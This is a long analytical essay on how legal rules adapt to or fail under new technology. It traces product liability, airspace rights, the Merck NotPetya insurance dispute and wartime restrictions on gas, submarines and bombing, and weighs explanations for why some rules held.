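American courts adopted the privity rule too, but in 1852 New York's highest court made an exception to it. In *Thomas v. Winchester*, a medicine dealer had labelled belladonna, a deadly poison, as extract of dandelion and sold it to a druggist, whose customer took it. The judges held the dealer liable to the patient because the mistake had put life in imminent danger. By contrast, they said, someone who hired a carelessly made wagon from a later owner could not sue the builder.

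For the next sixty years judges had to decide which products were more like poison and which were more like wagons. Judge Benjamin Cardozo (1916) traced their decisions in *MacPherson v Buick Motor Co*. In the 1870s courts did not hold the maker of a defective circular saw part or the maker of a steam boiler that exploded liable. In 1882 a court did hold the builder of a ninety-foot scaffold liable after a painter fell from it and died. Courts also imposed liability over bottled aerated water in 1908 and a restaurant's coffee urn in 1909. Like a wagon, a coffee urn is dangerous only if it is badly made.

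The legal scholar Edward Levi used this line of cases to explain how case law develops. According to a review of his book *An Introduction to Legal Reasoning*, Levi held that judges notice a similarity between two cases, state the rule they find in the first, and apply it to the second. The rule can grow a little each time without any judge admitting to changing it.

Donald MacPherson bought his Buick from a dealer. The car was moving at eight miles an hour when the spokes of a wooden wheel crumbled and the car collapsed, throwing him out. Buick had bought the wheel from another company and had not tested it. That company had supplied Buick with 80,000 wheels without earlier trouble. A jury found for MacPherson, and Buick lost its first appeal in 1914 and appealed again.

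Cardozo held for the majority that the exception was no longer confined to poisons, explosives and similar things. A maker must take care if its product is reasonably certain to endanger life when badly made and it knows that people other than the buyer will use the product without testing it again. Buick's car could do fifty miles an hour and had three seats. Under Buick's argument, the company would have owed a duty of care only to the dealer, the one person almost certain not to use the car.

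Cardozo wrote that the principle had not changed, only the things it applied to, which is how judges usually describe stretching a rule. His decision was closer to reinterpretation, because an exception for anything dangerous when badly made leaves little of the privity rule. Chief Judge Willard Bartlett pointed this out in dissent. He wrote that a weak wheel at eight miles an hour was no more dangerous on a car than on a horse-drawn carriage, and that courts had always refused claims about carriages. If the law was out of date, he argued, the legislature should change it. Bartlett seems to have been right about the precedents, since the wagon example of 1852 was almost MacPherson's case. But the legislature had left the privity rule alone for decades, and it was just as free to restore the rule after 1916.

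Results in other courts varied. In 1915 a federal appeals court, also sitting in New York, ruled for Cadillac in a case about another defective wheel. It reversed itself in the same litigation in 1919, when it could draw on Cardozo's opinion. Massachusetts kept the privity rule until 1946.

In Britain the question reached the House of Lords after a woman sued a ginger beer manufacturer, saying she had found a decomposed snail in a drink a friend had bought for her. In Scotland one judge let her claim go ahead and an appeal court stopped it, but in 1932 the Lords revived it by three votes to two. Lord Atkin, in the majority, treated *Winterbottom* as a decision about how the driver's lawyers had framed the claim. Lord Buckmaster, dissenting, asked "If one step, why not fifty?", repeating a worry Alderson had raised ninety years earlier.

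### Liability without carelessness

A textbook quoted in the law review article *One Step Forward Two Steps Back* (2026) credits Cardozo with having "substantially abolished the privity rule" for negligence cases. But a negligence claim requires proof that the manufacturer was careless. The evidence is usually inside the factory, and even a careful manufacturer may occasionally make a bad product. Plaintiffs could instead sue for breach of warranty, a promise about the product's quality, but warranty claims were subject to contract law's restrictions.

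In a 1944 case about an exploding Coca-Cola bottle, Roger Traynor, a judge on California's highest court, proposed dropping the need to prove carelessness. None of his colleagues joined him, but the whole court agreed with him in 1963, in a case about a home power tool. CALI's casebook chapter *Strict Products Liability* reproduces the facts. William Greenman's wife gave him a Shopsmith, a combined saw, drill and lathe, for Christmas in 1955. In 1957 he was turning a large piece of wood on it when the wood flew out and hit him on the forehead.

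In *Greenman v. Yuba Power Products, Inc.*, the manufacturer objected that Greenman had given notice of a breach of warranty later than the law of sales allowed. Traynor (1963) answered that the claim did not depend on a warranty. A manufacturer who markets a product, knowing that people will use it without inspecting it for defects, is strictly liable if a defect injures someone. The injured person still has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the injury.

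The following year the Supreme Court of California applied the rule to a car. Ford argued that the claimant had not shown that the car was defective when it left Ford's hands, because it had passed through other dealers, one of which had removed the power steering unit. The judges replied that strict liability covers defects "regardless of their source", so a company that sells a finished product cannot blame its suppliers or leave the final checks to its dealers. In 1965 the American Law Institute, a body of lawyers that writes influential summaries of the law, recommended strict liability for defective products, and most state courts adopted it over the next decade or so. Manufacturers then lobbied the legislatures, and many states passed laws that barred claims over old products or limited liability in other ways. In Europe most of the change came through legislation, beginning with a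 1985 directive whose replacement now matters for AI claims.

### Bombers over a chicken farm

An old maxim of English law held that whoever owns the soil owns everything up to the heavens (*cujus est solum, ejus est usque ad coelum*). The maxim worked well for centuries because the disputes were about things like a neighbour's overhanging roof. In 1906 New York's highest court applied the same principle to a telephone wire that crossed a plot of land without touching it. Taken literally, the maxim made every flight a trespass against every landowner beneath it.

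The US Congress dealt with most of this problem in the Air Commerce Act of 1926, which gave the public a right to fly through "navigable" airspace, meaning the air above the minimum safe altitudes set by regulators. By the 1940s the minimum for airliners was 500 feet by day and 1,000 feet at night. Congress had not said what a landowner could do about aircraft below those heights.

Thomas and Tinie Causby raised chickens on 2.8 acres near a small airfield outside Greensboro, North Carolina. In May 1942 the armed forces began using the airfield, and heavy bombers coming in to land passed 83 feet above the ground and 67 feet above the house. The frightened chickens flew into the walls, as many as ten died in a day, and after losing about 150 the Causbys gave up the business. They could not sue for trespass because the government was immune from such claims. According to Smithsonian magazine's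 *How Much of the Sky Overhead Do You Own?*, their lawyer relied instead on the Fifth Amendment, which requires the government to pay for private property it takes for public use. The case was therefore constitutional, but it depended on whether the air above the farm belonged to the Causbys, which was an old question of private law.

In *United States v. Causby*, Douglas (1946) wrote for a five-to-two majority that the old maxim "has no place in the modern world", because it would expose the operator of any transcontinental flight to countless lawsuits. But he wrote that landowners still needed control over the immediate reaches of the air, or they could not put up buildings or plant trees. He reasoned that the government would plainly have had to pay for an elevated railway over the farm at the same height as the planes, even if none of its supports stood on the Causbys' land. Flights over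 private land were therefore a taking if they were so low and so frequent that they directly interfered with its use.

The government pointed out that regulators had approved the glide path. Douglas answered that a glide path tells pilots how to land, and that Congress had opened only the air above the minimum safe altitude to the public. This distinction is rather weak, since an aircraft cannot land without flying below that altitude. The government had also made Douglas's task easier by conceding that flights would be a taking if they made land uninhabitable.

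Justice Hugo Black dissented. He thought noise and glare were at most an ordinary civil wrong, and that nobody would say noisy cars on a highway had taken the houses beside it. More importantly, he objected that a constitutional ruling would restrict Congress, which was better equipped to balance the interests of landowners and aviation. He was partly right. In 1958 Congress extended the definition of navigable airspace to include the air that aircraft need for taking off and landing, but four years later the Supreme Court held that the county that ran Pittsburgh's airport still owed compensation to a homeowner under the flight path. This has hardly hindered air travel, though, because airports can buy land or pay the worst-affected neighbours.

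The Causbys received $1,060 for the loss in value of their land and $375 for the chickens. Douglas had declined to say how high a landowner's rights extend, and courts have decided later disputes case by case. Delivery drones will make the lack of a set height more awkward, because they fly low enough to enter the air that Douglas left to landowners but may disturb them far less than a bomber would.

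### Merck's computers and the war exclusion

Companies write many of their own rules in contracts, and these can go out of date just as statutes do. Insurers have excluded war from their policies since the eighteenth century, when London underwriters stopped covering it in ordinary marine insurance. They exclude it because war can cause enormous losses to many customers at once, and nobody can calculate a sensible premium for it. Variants of the phrase "hostile or warlike action" have appeared in these exclusions since the 1950s.

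On 27 June 2017 the malware NotPetya spread from Ukraine around the world. Hackers had broken into the company that made M.E. Doc, a program that firms in Ukraine used to send tax data to the government, and had hidden the malware in the program's updates. According to the New Jersey Appellate Division's decision in *Merck & Co., Inc. v. ACE American Insurance Company* (2023), the American drug company Merck had a server in Ukraine running the program. The malware infected about 10,000 of Merck's machines within ninety seconds and more than 40,000 in the end, encrypting their data and displaying a ransom demand. It reached at least 64 countries, including Russia, where it hit the oil company Rosneft.

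According to the ABA Journal's *'Warlike action' exclusion didn't protect insurers from Merck's cyberattack claim*, Merck put its losses from the attack at more than $1.4 billion and claimed on 26 property policies. The policies insured "all risks" of physical loss or damage, and they defined physical damage to include the destruction or corruption of computer data. The contracts therefore settled whether deleting files counts as damage, a question on which governments still disagree when they apply the law of war.

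The dispute was about an exclusion for loss caused by "hostile or warlike action in time of peace or war" by a government, its armed forces or its agents. The insurers' consultant concluded that people working for Russia were very likely responsible for NotPetya. The insurers accepted that "warlike" might not fit, but argued that "hostile" covers anything a government does out of ill will.

The trial judge rejected this in December 2021. The exclusion's wording had barely changed for years, although both sides knew that cyberattacks were becoming more common and that some came from states. The insurers could have rewritten it but had not, so Merck was entitled to think it covered only traditional warfare. The law firm DAC Beachcroft's *Merck prevails on war clause appeal* (2023) calls this judgment "sparsely reasoned".

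The appeal judges gave fuller reasons in May 2023. An insurer must prove that an exclusion applies, and courts read exclusions narrowly and interpret ambiguous wording in the policyholder's favor. Applying these rules, the judges found that the exclusion required military action and that a government's ill will was not enough. They did not need to decide whether Russia was responsible.

They also looked at how courts had treated similar clauses. A war exclusion barred payment for a passenger who died on the *Lusitania*, because a German submarine had sunk the ship on its government's orders during a war. A milk plant near Saigon lost its claim after a military flare drifted onto it and started a fire. But the insurers of an airliner that hijackers blew up could not rely on their war exclusion. When two ships in a wartime convoy collided through bad navigation, judges attributed the loss to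 the navigation rather than the war.

The judges had good reason to read "hostile" narrowly, since the insurers' meaning would exclude almost any harm that a government causes on purpose. They were less convincing in placing the attack wholly outside any armed conflict. Russia and Ukraine had been fighting since 2014, the malware entered through Ukrainian tax software, and in 2020 the United States had charged six Russian military intelligence officers over operations that included NotPetya. The convoy case may be a better answer to the insurers. A war can contribute to a loss without being a close enough cause for a war clause to apply.

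Some insurers had already settled with Merck, and the eight that remained were disputing about $700 million. Bloomberg Law's *Merck $1.4 Billion Cyberhack Settlement Ends 'Warlike' Act Claim* (2024) reported that New Jersey's Supreme Court had agreed to hear their appeal, but they settled the day before the hearing. Insurance Journal's *Merck Settles Coverage Dispute With Insurers Over War Exclusion in NotPetya Attack* (2024) adds that the terms are confidential. The food company Mondelez had settled a similar case against Zurich in October 2022, so the industry news service Zywave counts the two Merck rulings as the only case law on the subject.

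### How insurers rewrote the exclusion

Insurers had begun changing their wording before any court ruled against them. The Lloyd's Market Association's *Cyber War and Cyber Operation Exclusion Clauses* (2021), a bulletin from the trade body for underwriters at the Lloyd's of London insurance market, set out four model clauses for policies that specifically insure against cyberattacks. It came out eleven days before the trial judgment. One of the older standard war clauses dated from 1938, according to Intelligent Insurer's *Born of frustration*, and did not mention cyberattacks. In August 2022 Lloyd's told its underwriters that, from 31 March 2023, policies specifically covering cyberattacks must exclude losses from state-backed attacks unless Lloyd's agreed otherwise.

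A revised version of the most widely used clause, the Lloyd's Market Association's *War and Cyber Operation Exclusion No. 4* (2023), defines war as armed conflict "involving physical force", so malware alone cannot amount to war. The clause separately excludes state cyber operations that are part of a war or the immediate preparation for one, and those that do major harm to a state's security or essential services, such as banking or health care. Under the second exclusion, the policy still covers affected computers outside the harmed state.

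If NotPetya was not part of a war, Ukraine would probably count as an impacted state under this clause, and an insurer would have to pay for the computers in New Jersey but not for those in Ukraine. If the attack was part of the war between Russia and Ukraine, the policy would cover none of them, because the exception for computers elsewhere does not apply to the paragraph on war. A company in Merck's position could therefore still face an expensive argument about whether the hackers were taking part in a war. *State backed cyber attack wordings* (Turk, 2024), a bulletin from Lloyd's chief underwriting officer, removed one way to avoid this problem. From January 2025, underwriters who want to cover cyberattacks carried out as part of a conventional war must do so in a clear, separate grant of cover.

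An insurer also has to show that a state was behind the attack, and only some versions of the model clauses set out how to establish this. The Lloyd's Market Association's *Cyber War Clauses* (2025), a list of approved wordings from more than a dozen insurers and brokers, repeatedly warns that underwriters using a clause without such a provision must explain to Lloyd's how they will deal with the issue. Today's General Counsel's *Lloyd's Bulletin Y5381 Has The Market In A Tizzy* (2022) reported fears that the change would cause more disputes over who was behind an attack. According to S&P Global, customers also complained about the wording, and many wrongly believed that all the model clauses excluded every attack by a state. The clause does not define how much harm is "major", so a court will probably have to decide.

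### Why these disputes got answers, and what the answers cost

Each of these questions reached a judge because somebody had lost money or been hurt, as MacPherson was when a wheel failed, and had a defendant to sue. Under international law, an injured state usually cannot sue in this way. Iran could not bring the makers of Stuxnet before a court that had to rule, so nobody had to decide whether the sabotage was an unlawful use of force.

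The judges also had to give reasons, which lawyers could attack on appeal or use in other cases. Bartlett's dissent sets out the case against Cardozo's opinion so clearly that readers can judge how far the majority moved the law. Governments that decline to say whether a cyber operation was illegal give no comparable reasons for lawyers to challenge or reuse.

A court's ruling need not be final. Legislatures cut back strict liability, and insurers replaced the policy wording that the New Jersey judges had interpreted against them. Insurers could act quickly because policies usually run for a year and new wording can be added at renewal. When a court relies on a constitution, as in *Causby*, the legislature has much less room to change the result.

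Delay was the most obvious drawback. Greenman waited more than five years for the final ruling on his injury. Merck waited more than five and a half for its appeal judgment and then settled. The privity rule lasted 74 years in New York, from *Winterbottom* to *MacPherson*, while people with injuries much like MacPherson's went without compensation or did not sue. Settlements add to the delay because the parties may pay to avoid the ruling that others are waiting for.

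The change was also somewhat unfair to defendants. Buick had to pay under a rule that New York's courts had not clearly stated when it sold the car, and that a federal court in the same state had just rejected. A criminal court could not properly have convicted anyone on that basis. This is easier to accept in private law because the defendant loses money rather than liberty, and a manufacturer can insure against claims and spread the cost over its prices. That reasoning is weaker when the defendant is a small firm or a private person who could not have foreseen the change.

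## What explains why some rules adapt and others lapse?

Governments tried to restrict submarines, bombing and poison gas at the same series of conferences, starting at The Hague in 1899. By 1942 most of the limits on submarines and bombing had collapsed, but the armies fighting in Europe were not using gas against each other. Morrow (2009), in *The Laws of War as an International Institution*, finds that over the twentieth century states generally followed the chemical weapons treaties but not the limits on targeting civilians, while the rules on prisoners worked in some wars and not in others.

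The usual explanations are how useful the weapon was, how clear and well accepted the rule was, what the armed forces were used to doing, and whether the enemy could retaliate. Poison gas is a good test of them because the first ban failed within a year of the outbreak of war and the second largely held.

### How the first ban on gas failed

The gas declaration of 1899 covered only projectiles whose "sole object" was to spread asphyxiating or harmful gases. Hardly any army had such shells. The American delegate, the naval captain Alfred Mahan, refused to support the ban, partly because nobody could yet know whether gas would be crueller than other weapons or would decide battles. He also remarked that people had called every new weapon barbarous before adopting it. Most of the other governments accepted the declaration. Watts's survey, *Regulation-Tolerant Weapons, Regulation-Resistant Weapons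 and the Law of War* (2015), cites the political scientist Price's view that the declaration was unusual because it banned gas shells altogether, even against soldiers in the field, rather than only protecting civilians from them.

The German army first got around the words "sole object". In October 1914 its artillery fired shells that held both lead shot and an irritant powder, so spreading the irritant was not their only purpose. On 22 April 1915, near Ypres in Belgium, it got around the word "projectiles" by releasing about 150 tonnes of chlorine from nearly 6,000 cylinders in its trenches and letting the wind carry the gas over the French lines. The Hague Regulations also banned "poison or poisoned weapons", but Germany denied that this old rule covered gas.

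At Ypres the German army did the opposite of stretching the rule. It kept to the narrowest meaning of the words, as the Reichsgericht had done when it held that electric current was not a "thing". A narrow reading in a criminal court protects the accused from the state, but here the state was reading the rule for its own benefit, and no judge could correct it.

Britain released chlorine from cylinders at Loos that September. Both sides were soon firing shells made only to spread gas, which broke the declaration under any interpretation, and each side called its own use a reprisal. Watts cites an estimate of up to 66 million gas shells and more than a million soldiers affected. By 1918 the Red Cross, which normally works confidentially, was publicly appealing for an end to gas warfare.

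The evidence is thin for the more favourable view, which Watts also reports, that the declaration helped restrain both sides for a considerable part of the war. The war was less than nine months old at the time of the gas attack at Ypres, and armies needed some of that time to find a suitable gas and a way to deliver it.

### Why the second ban held better

The treaty signed at Washington in 1922 would have banned gas and kept submarines from attacking merchant ships, but it never took effect because France refused to ratify it. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 took over the gas ban and closed two loopholes by prohibiting the use in war of "asphyxiating, poisonous or other gases", however an army delivers them and whatever else the weapon does.

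The Protocol did not forbid making or storing gas, and the major powers ratified it with reservations. France, for example, was bound only towards other parties, and only until an enemy or an enemy's ally broke the Protocol. In practice these governments had promised only not to use gas first. The United States did not ratify until 1975.

The main powers entered the Second World War with large stocks of poison gas, and British civilians carried gas masks. The restraint on using gas might have broken down at moments such as December 1943, when German bombers attacking the Italian port of Bari hit an American ship that was secretly carrying mustard gas. The gas injured more than 600 servicemen, but neither side took this as the start of gas warfare.

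The restraint had limits, though. Italy used mustard gas in Ethiopia in 1935–1936, although both countries were parties to the Protocol. Japan, which had not ratified it, repeatedly fired gas shells in China. The German government kept gas off the battlefield but murdered millions of people with it in extermination camps, so its army's restraint did not come from a general horror of gas.

### Fear of retaliation

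The simplest explanation, suggested by the reservations of 1925, is that each side held back because the other could reply in kind. In June 1943 Roosevelt promised that the United States would not use gas first but would retaliate in full if an enemy used it. In July 1944, with German flying bombs falling on London, Churchill asked the British chiefs of staff to study a gas attack on Germany. He thought moral objections absurd. He wrote that people had regarded the bombing of open cities as forbidden in the previous war and now everybody did it, and he compared the change to fashions in skirts. The chiefs advised against using gas because it would not be decisive and Germany would use it on British cities.

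Germany had even more reason to use chemical weapons, because it had made some 12,000 tonnes of tabun, a nerve agent far deadlier than anything the Allies had. When Hitler asked about it in 1943, an industrial chemist told him that the Allies probably had nerve agents too. They did not, but the belief seems to have deterred Germany from using tabun.

The pattern of gas use also fits this explanation, since Ethiopia and China could not retaliate with gas, and neither could Iran when Iraq began using it in the 1980s.

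Fear of retaliation cannot be the whole explanation, however. Price and Tannenwald, in a chapter of *The Culture of National Security* (1996), list wars in which an army refrained from using gas against an enemy that could not have replied in kind, including the Korean War, the French wars in Indochina and Algeria, and the American campaign against Japan. Gas would have been militarily useful against Japanese soldiers dug into caves and tunnels. Some entries are open to dispute, such as the Soviet war in Afghanistan, where the US government alleged in 1980 that Soviet forces had used chemical agents, and Vietnam, where American forces used tear gas and herbicides. Even without those two, the list is long enough to show that something besides fear restrained armies. Price and Tannenwald argue that gas had acquired a stigma that other weapons lacked.

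Retaliation also worked very differently for bombing. Britain and Germany could each bomb the other's cities, but the threat did not prevent the raids, and both sides used each raid to justify the next. The economist Thomas Schelling explained the contrast by arguing that both sides can recognise "no gas" as a limit without discussing it, whereas "some gas" raises endless questions about how much, where and against whom. The rule on bombing always allowed some attacks, such as those on factories and railway yards, but crews often missed, and nobody could easily tell a stray bomb from a deliberate one. With submarines the threat was unequal from the start, since Britain lived on imports by sea and Germany depended on them much less.

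### How useful the weapon is

Royse argued in *Aerial Bombardment and the International Regulation of Warfare* (1928) that the more effective a weapon is, the less likely the rules of war are to restrict it. On this view, governments give up weapons they can do without and keep the others, whatever humanitarian reasons they cite.

The record supports much of this. American submarines sank more than half of the merchant tonnage that Japan lost, and American commanders would not give up that advantage to follow a rule about lifeboats. Gas, by contrast, was a disappointing weapon. It killed perhaps 90,000 soldiers in the First World War, about one in a hundred of the military dead. It depended on the weather and could drift back over the troops who released it, as some of the British chlorine did at Loos. Masks reduced its effect, although they also burden the wearer. Watts cites an experiment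 in which soldiers who spent seven hours in protective clothing in the heat made 17 to 23 per cent more mental errors.

A recent example also suits Royse's argument. In 1997 a large group of countries adopted a treaty banning anti-personnel landmines. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, all neighbours of Russia, left it between December 2025 and February 2026 because they had decided they might need mines.

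But "effective" is hard to define. Tabun was extremely effective, and Germany left it in storage. If a weapon counts as ineffective whenever the enemy would use it too, the theory is no different from the retaliation account. Effectiveness also does not always work against restraint. Wrage's *Compliance with Aerial Bombing Norms* compares 1939–1945 with 1990–2004. American crews early in the Second World War joked that they could hit any city, as long as it was big enough, while their successors could hit a single window on a chosen floor. A precise bomb is a better weapon than an inaccurate one, and it also makes it easier to spare civilians. Royse's rule works best for outright bans and explains less about limits on how armies use weapons they intend to keep.

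### The strength of a rule and the habits of an army

*Which Norms Matter?* (Legro 2007, first published 1997) tests whether strong rules restrain governments better than weak ones. Legro needed a definition of strength that did not depend on whether anyone had obeyed the rule, since otherwise the answer would be circular. The essay uses three measures. Specificity is how clearly a rule sets out what it allows and forbids. Durability is how long it has been in effect and how well it has survived challenges and violations. Concordance is how widely governments accept it in treaties and diplomacy.

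Legro then compared the interwar rules with what the main powers did from 1939. By these measures, the submarine rule should have held best, the ban on gas second best and the limits on bombing worst. But the submarine rule broke down within weeks, the limits on bombing lasted until the spring of 1940, and the ban on gas held, so a strong rule did not guarantee restraint.

Legro's own explanation is organisational culture, meaning an armed service's settled beliefs about how it ought to fight. These beliefs shape what the service buys and trains for, and so what it can offer a government in a crisis. The German submarine arm had prepared to attack trade and pressed for permission to do so. The Royal Navy saw submarines as an aid to the battle fleet. When Germany began sinking merchant ships without warning, the navy did not order its own submarines to do the same until April 1940. The Royal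 Air Force had justified its independence by its ability to bomb an enemy's homeland, whereas the German air force trained more to support troops on the ground. Most armies regarded gas as a nuisance that slowed their own advance, so they stored it but had little wish to use it.

Unlike the others, this theory explains why two countries with the same weapon and the same treaty behaved differently. It also fits the American navy, if the historian Talbott is right that the decision to wage unrestricted submarine warfare came well before Pearl Harbor.

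Legro's cultural explanation has two difficulties. First, law can itself shape culture. If British officers neglected gas between the wars partly because a treaty had banned it and the public loathed it, then the rule explains some of what Legro attributes to culture. Second, historians infer an organisation's culture largely from its doctrine and purchases, which are already close to the conduct that culture is meant to explain. An army that has not trained to use gas will probably not use it, but this does not explain why it did not train.

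Legro's measure of specificity may also have missed what mattered about the wording. The London Protocol of 1936 laid down a specific procedure, but it had two exceptions and left "merchant vessel" undefined. The gas rule was a simple ban. The submarine rule was also much harder to obey, because a captain had to surface and expose the crew, whereas a general who gave up gas still had explosive shells.

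The interwar submarine treaties included a concrete duty to put a ship's crew in a place of safety. Submarine captains understood it well enough, but their governments judged the disadvantages of following it too great. This is a reason to doubt the claim in *Navigating the Minefield* (Bell, 2025), a US Army War College paper on autonomous weapons, that the treaties' failure proves abstract principles cannot regulate a transformative weapon. The paper's other lesson, that governments under pressure in war will drop restrictions in the name of military necessity, has much better support.

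### Rules written in advance

The rules of 1899 tried to regulate in advance. Sawers argued in 2017 that such attempts produce vague rules. This may be because a government does not know, before a weapon has been used, whether it will gain or lose from a ban, so it prefers words that commit it to little. It also has no incidents to learn from, and cannot name the practices that will later matter.

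The law on cyber operations fits this description, since governments agree that humanitarian law applies but mostly decline to say what it forbids. The Hague declarations fit less well. The gas declaration was precise, but its drafters guessed wrong about how armies would use gas. The ban on bombing from balloons was worded broadly enough, but it had an expiry date. Ignorance seems to produce several kinds of defect, including vagueness.

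Regulation in advance can also succeed. In 1995 governments banned laser weapons designed to blind people permanently, before anybody had used one in battle. According to Watts, the US Army reportedly had at least ten laser systems in development at the time, though mainly to disable optical equipment and not to blind soldiers. The drafters avoided the mistake of 1899 by covering lasers designed to blind "as their sole combat function or as one of their combat functions", so adding another purpose to the weapon does not exempt it. The Center for a New American Security, an American think tank, counts this among the cases where arms control has worked remarkably well (CNAS, 2022). It was an easy case, however, because armies had other ways of putting an enemy soldier out of action and kept the lasers they valued for finding ranges and guiding bombs.

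### How technology makes a treaty obsolete

Even a well-drafted treaty may outlive the conditions it was written for. Crootof's *Jurisprudential Space Junk* deals with treaties that new technology has made obsolete. The title compares them to debris left in orbit after a satellite stops working. The 1907 declaration on balloons is a candidate because it is still formally in force but almost universally ignored.

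States could amend outdated treaties, but they seldom do. *Treaty Stasis* describes two obstacles. Once a treaty is open for one small change, governments start bargaining over its other provisions. And if only some parties accept the change, different rules apply between different pairs of states. Treaties that set out general principles are easier to adapt because lawyers can reinterpret them without amending the text.

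States may also change what a treaty requires by acting differently. Crootof (2016), in *Change Without Consent*, examined treaties on subjects from trade to armed conflict that contain provisions hard to reconcile with how states later behaved. Other states accepted this conduct rather than condemning it as illegal, and Crootof argues that customary law had modified the treaties. This describes fairly well what happened to the term "merchant vessel" in the London Protocol. One risk is that a state that breaks a treaty can hope its breach will start a new custom.

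The gas rule shows how broad wording can let a rule adapt. The words "other gases" covered nerve agents, which chemists discovered in the 1930s, without any amendment. But they also led to a long argument over what else the rule covered. During the Vietnam War, the United States maintained that the Protocol did not cover tear gas or herbicides. In 1969 the UN General Assembly declared, by 80 votes to 3 with 36 abstentions, that it covered all chemical agents used in war, but with so many abstentions the vote did little to settle the matter.

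The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 forbids tear gas as a method of warfare but lets police use it. More importantly, the convention covers any toxic chemical unless the user intends it for a permitted purpose, so the rule also applies to newly invented chemicals. It removed the right to retaliate with chemical weapons and required states to destroy their stocks under inspection. Watts points out that the end of the Cold War made such inspections acceptable. The United States destroyed the last declared stocks in 2023. Although the written rules had adapted so thoroughly, Syria used chemical weapons after 2012.

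### Six properties of a weapon

Watts tries to combine several of these explanations by surveying weapons from the crossbow to the atomic bomb for properties that make governments willing to accept a rule. Watts calls weapons that governments have been willing to restrict "regulation-tolerant" and those they have been unwilling to restrict "regulation-resistant."

The first factor is effectiveness, which Watts divides into two parts. Some weapons reach enemies an army otherwise could not, as submarines and aircraft did, and others may win a war outright. States have rarely given up either kind. Novelty can make a ban easier or harder, since governments accepted early bans on gas and on bombing from balloons but resisted early bans on submarines and nuclear weapons. The last factor is deployment. The more widely armies already hold a weapon, the harder it is to ban, though they may still accept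 limits on its use.

Medical compatibility, the least obvious criterion, is whether army surgeons can treat the wounds a weapon causes. They know how to treat wounds from bullets and metal fragments, and efforts to ban weapons that cause such wounds have mostly failed. Governments readily banned weapons whose fragments do not show up on X-rays, because surgeons cannot find them. Disruptiveness is the threat a weapon poses to those who dominate with existing ones. Watts reads a church council's twelfth-century ban on the crossbow as an attempt to protect mounted nobles from being shot by their social inferiors, and the ban did not work. Notoriety is public disgust, which may be almost instinctive, as with poison, or the result of years of campaigning, as with landmines.

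Gas was regulation-tolerant by most of Watts's six properties. It was marginally effective, not widely deployed in 1899, hard for doctors to treat and notorious. But Watts doesn't weight the properties, so the reader has to guess the result when they conflict. Poison disrupted societies by killing their rulers, which ought to make it resistant to regulation, yet states accepted the ban easily. Watts answers that poison disrupted politics and not the battlefield. That may be right, but similar distinctions could explain away the counterexamples to almost any theory. Watts concedes that politics, culture, timing and even personalities may matter more than the weapon's properties, and that a weapon may resist a ban while tolerating restrictions on its use.

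The criteria also concern whether states will agree to a rule, and only indirectly whether they will obey it. Governments resisted a ban on submarines and readily accepted the rule on how to use them, but their agreement did not ensure that they obeyed it.

### The cases side by side

The table compares the five cases on the main factors. The columns on submarines, bombing and gas cover the Second World War, and the gas column covers only the fighting in Europe.

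| Factor | Submarines | Bombing | Gas | Cyber operations | Private law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of the restricted conduct (Royse, Watts) | Very high | Air forces believed it very high | Doubtful | High, especially without physical damage | High: cars, aircraft, cheap insurance |
| Wording of the rule (Legro) | Detailed, with exceptions | Vague | Short, few exceptions | Vague below physical damage | Clear for old products, unclear for new ones |
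| Acceptance (Legro) | Nearly every belligerent | Conditional promises and an ill-fitting treaty article | Most belligerents, but not the United States or Japan | All accept the law, few define "attack" | Binds everyone in the jurisdiction |
| Habits of the organisation (Legro) | German and American navies ready to attack trade | British air force built around bombing | Armies disliked gas | Agencies used to secrecy | Judges used to extending precedents |
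| Written before wide use? (Sawers) | Yes, then restated in 1930 and 1936 | Partly | First ban yes, second no | Yes | Yes |
| Could the victim answer in kind? | Not equally | Yes | Yes | Only after identifying the attacker | No, but the victim could sue |
| Public disgust (Watts) | Strong in 1915, weaker later | Strong before the war, weaker during it | Strong throughout | Weak | Varied |
| Outcome | Ignored, later reinterpreted | Ignored, then replaced in 1977 | Mostly obeyed | Stretched to physical damage, otherwise unsettled | Reinterpreted, sometimes replaced |

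No single factor in the table explains which rules held and which failed. The submarine rule was detailed and widely accepted but still failed, and cities were bombed even when the victim could retaliate in kind. Gas is the only wartime case that combined a weapon of doubtful value, an enemy able to retaliate and public revulsion, so the table cannot show which of these mattered most. The use of gas in Ethiopia, China and Iran is some evidence that the threat of retaliation mattered, and American restraint against Japan suggests that other factors did too.

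Cyber operations cannot help anyone choose among these theories, because all of them predict little or no restraint. Royse would expect none because the operations are useful, Legro because the rule is unspecific, and Sawers because states are regulating in advance. The retaliation account predicts little because a victim may not know whom to retaliate against.

The explanations from Royse, Legro and Watts fit private law worst, since all three were writing about war, but one idea does carry over. In *Causby*, Justice Douglas dropped the maxim that landowners own the sky above their land because it would have stopped air travel, which is roughly what Royse would have predicted. But Douglas could keep part of the old protection by making the government pay. A court can let a useful technology continue and require compensation for the harm it does, while the London Protocol gave submarine commanders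 no similar option. Perhaps that is why private law has so often adapted rules where navies abandoned them, although private law also had judges who were obliged to decide the cases before them.

### How far the evidence goes

All these theories rest on a few cases, and the cases are not independent. The submarine campaign, the bombing and the restraint on gas happened in one war, among the same governments, and each affected the others. Churchill, for example, considered gas because Germany was attacking London from the air. Legro gets some additional comparisons by looking at several countries for each weapon, but those countries were reacting to one another. With six criteria and perhaps twenty weapons, Watts was almost certain to find some pattern.

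Hindsight also makes it easy to call gas ineffective, because we now know that armies did without it. Planners in the 1930s expected gas attacks on cities in the first days of a war, and their governments handed out tens of millions of masks. A fair test of Royse's argument would use what officers believed about a weapon when they made their decisions, and those beliefs are harder to establish than casualty figures.

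The strength of a rule may be the hardest thing to measure. Counting violations is not enough, because the reaction to a violation also matters. Italy tried to hide its use of gas in Ethiopia, and Syria denied using it at all. Governments do not usually lie about conduct they think everyone accepts. By the same reasoning, the rule against bombing civilians still had some force in 1942, though it did not protect the people of Hamburg. British ministers were then telling Parliament that the bombers aimed at military objectives.

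*Alternate Endings of Norm Contestation*, a chapter by the political scientist Stimmer, offers a newer measure of a rule's strength. By this measure, a rule is stronger when expectations about it are clearer, are shared by more of the states that matter, or cover more situations. Stimmer sorts disputes by whether states agree on the justification, on the action, on both or on neither. The reaction to the 2022 Viasat operation is fairly close to agreement on the action alone, since the European Union condemned the operation without naming any rule of humanitarian law. Agreement of this kind leaves the rule about as unclear as before. However, the measure depends on public statements, and governments may not reveal their real expectations.

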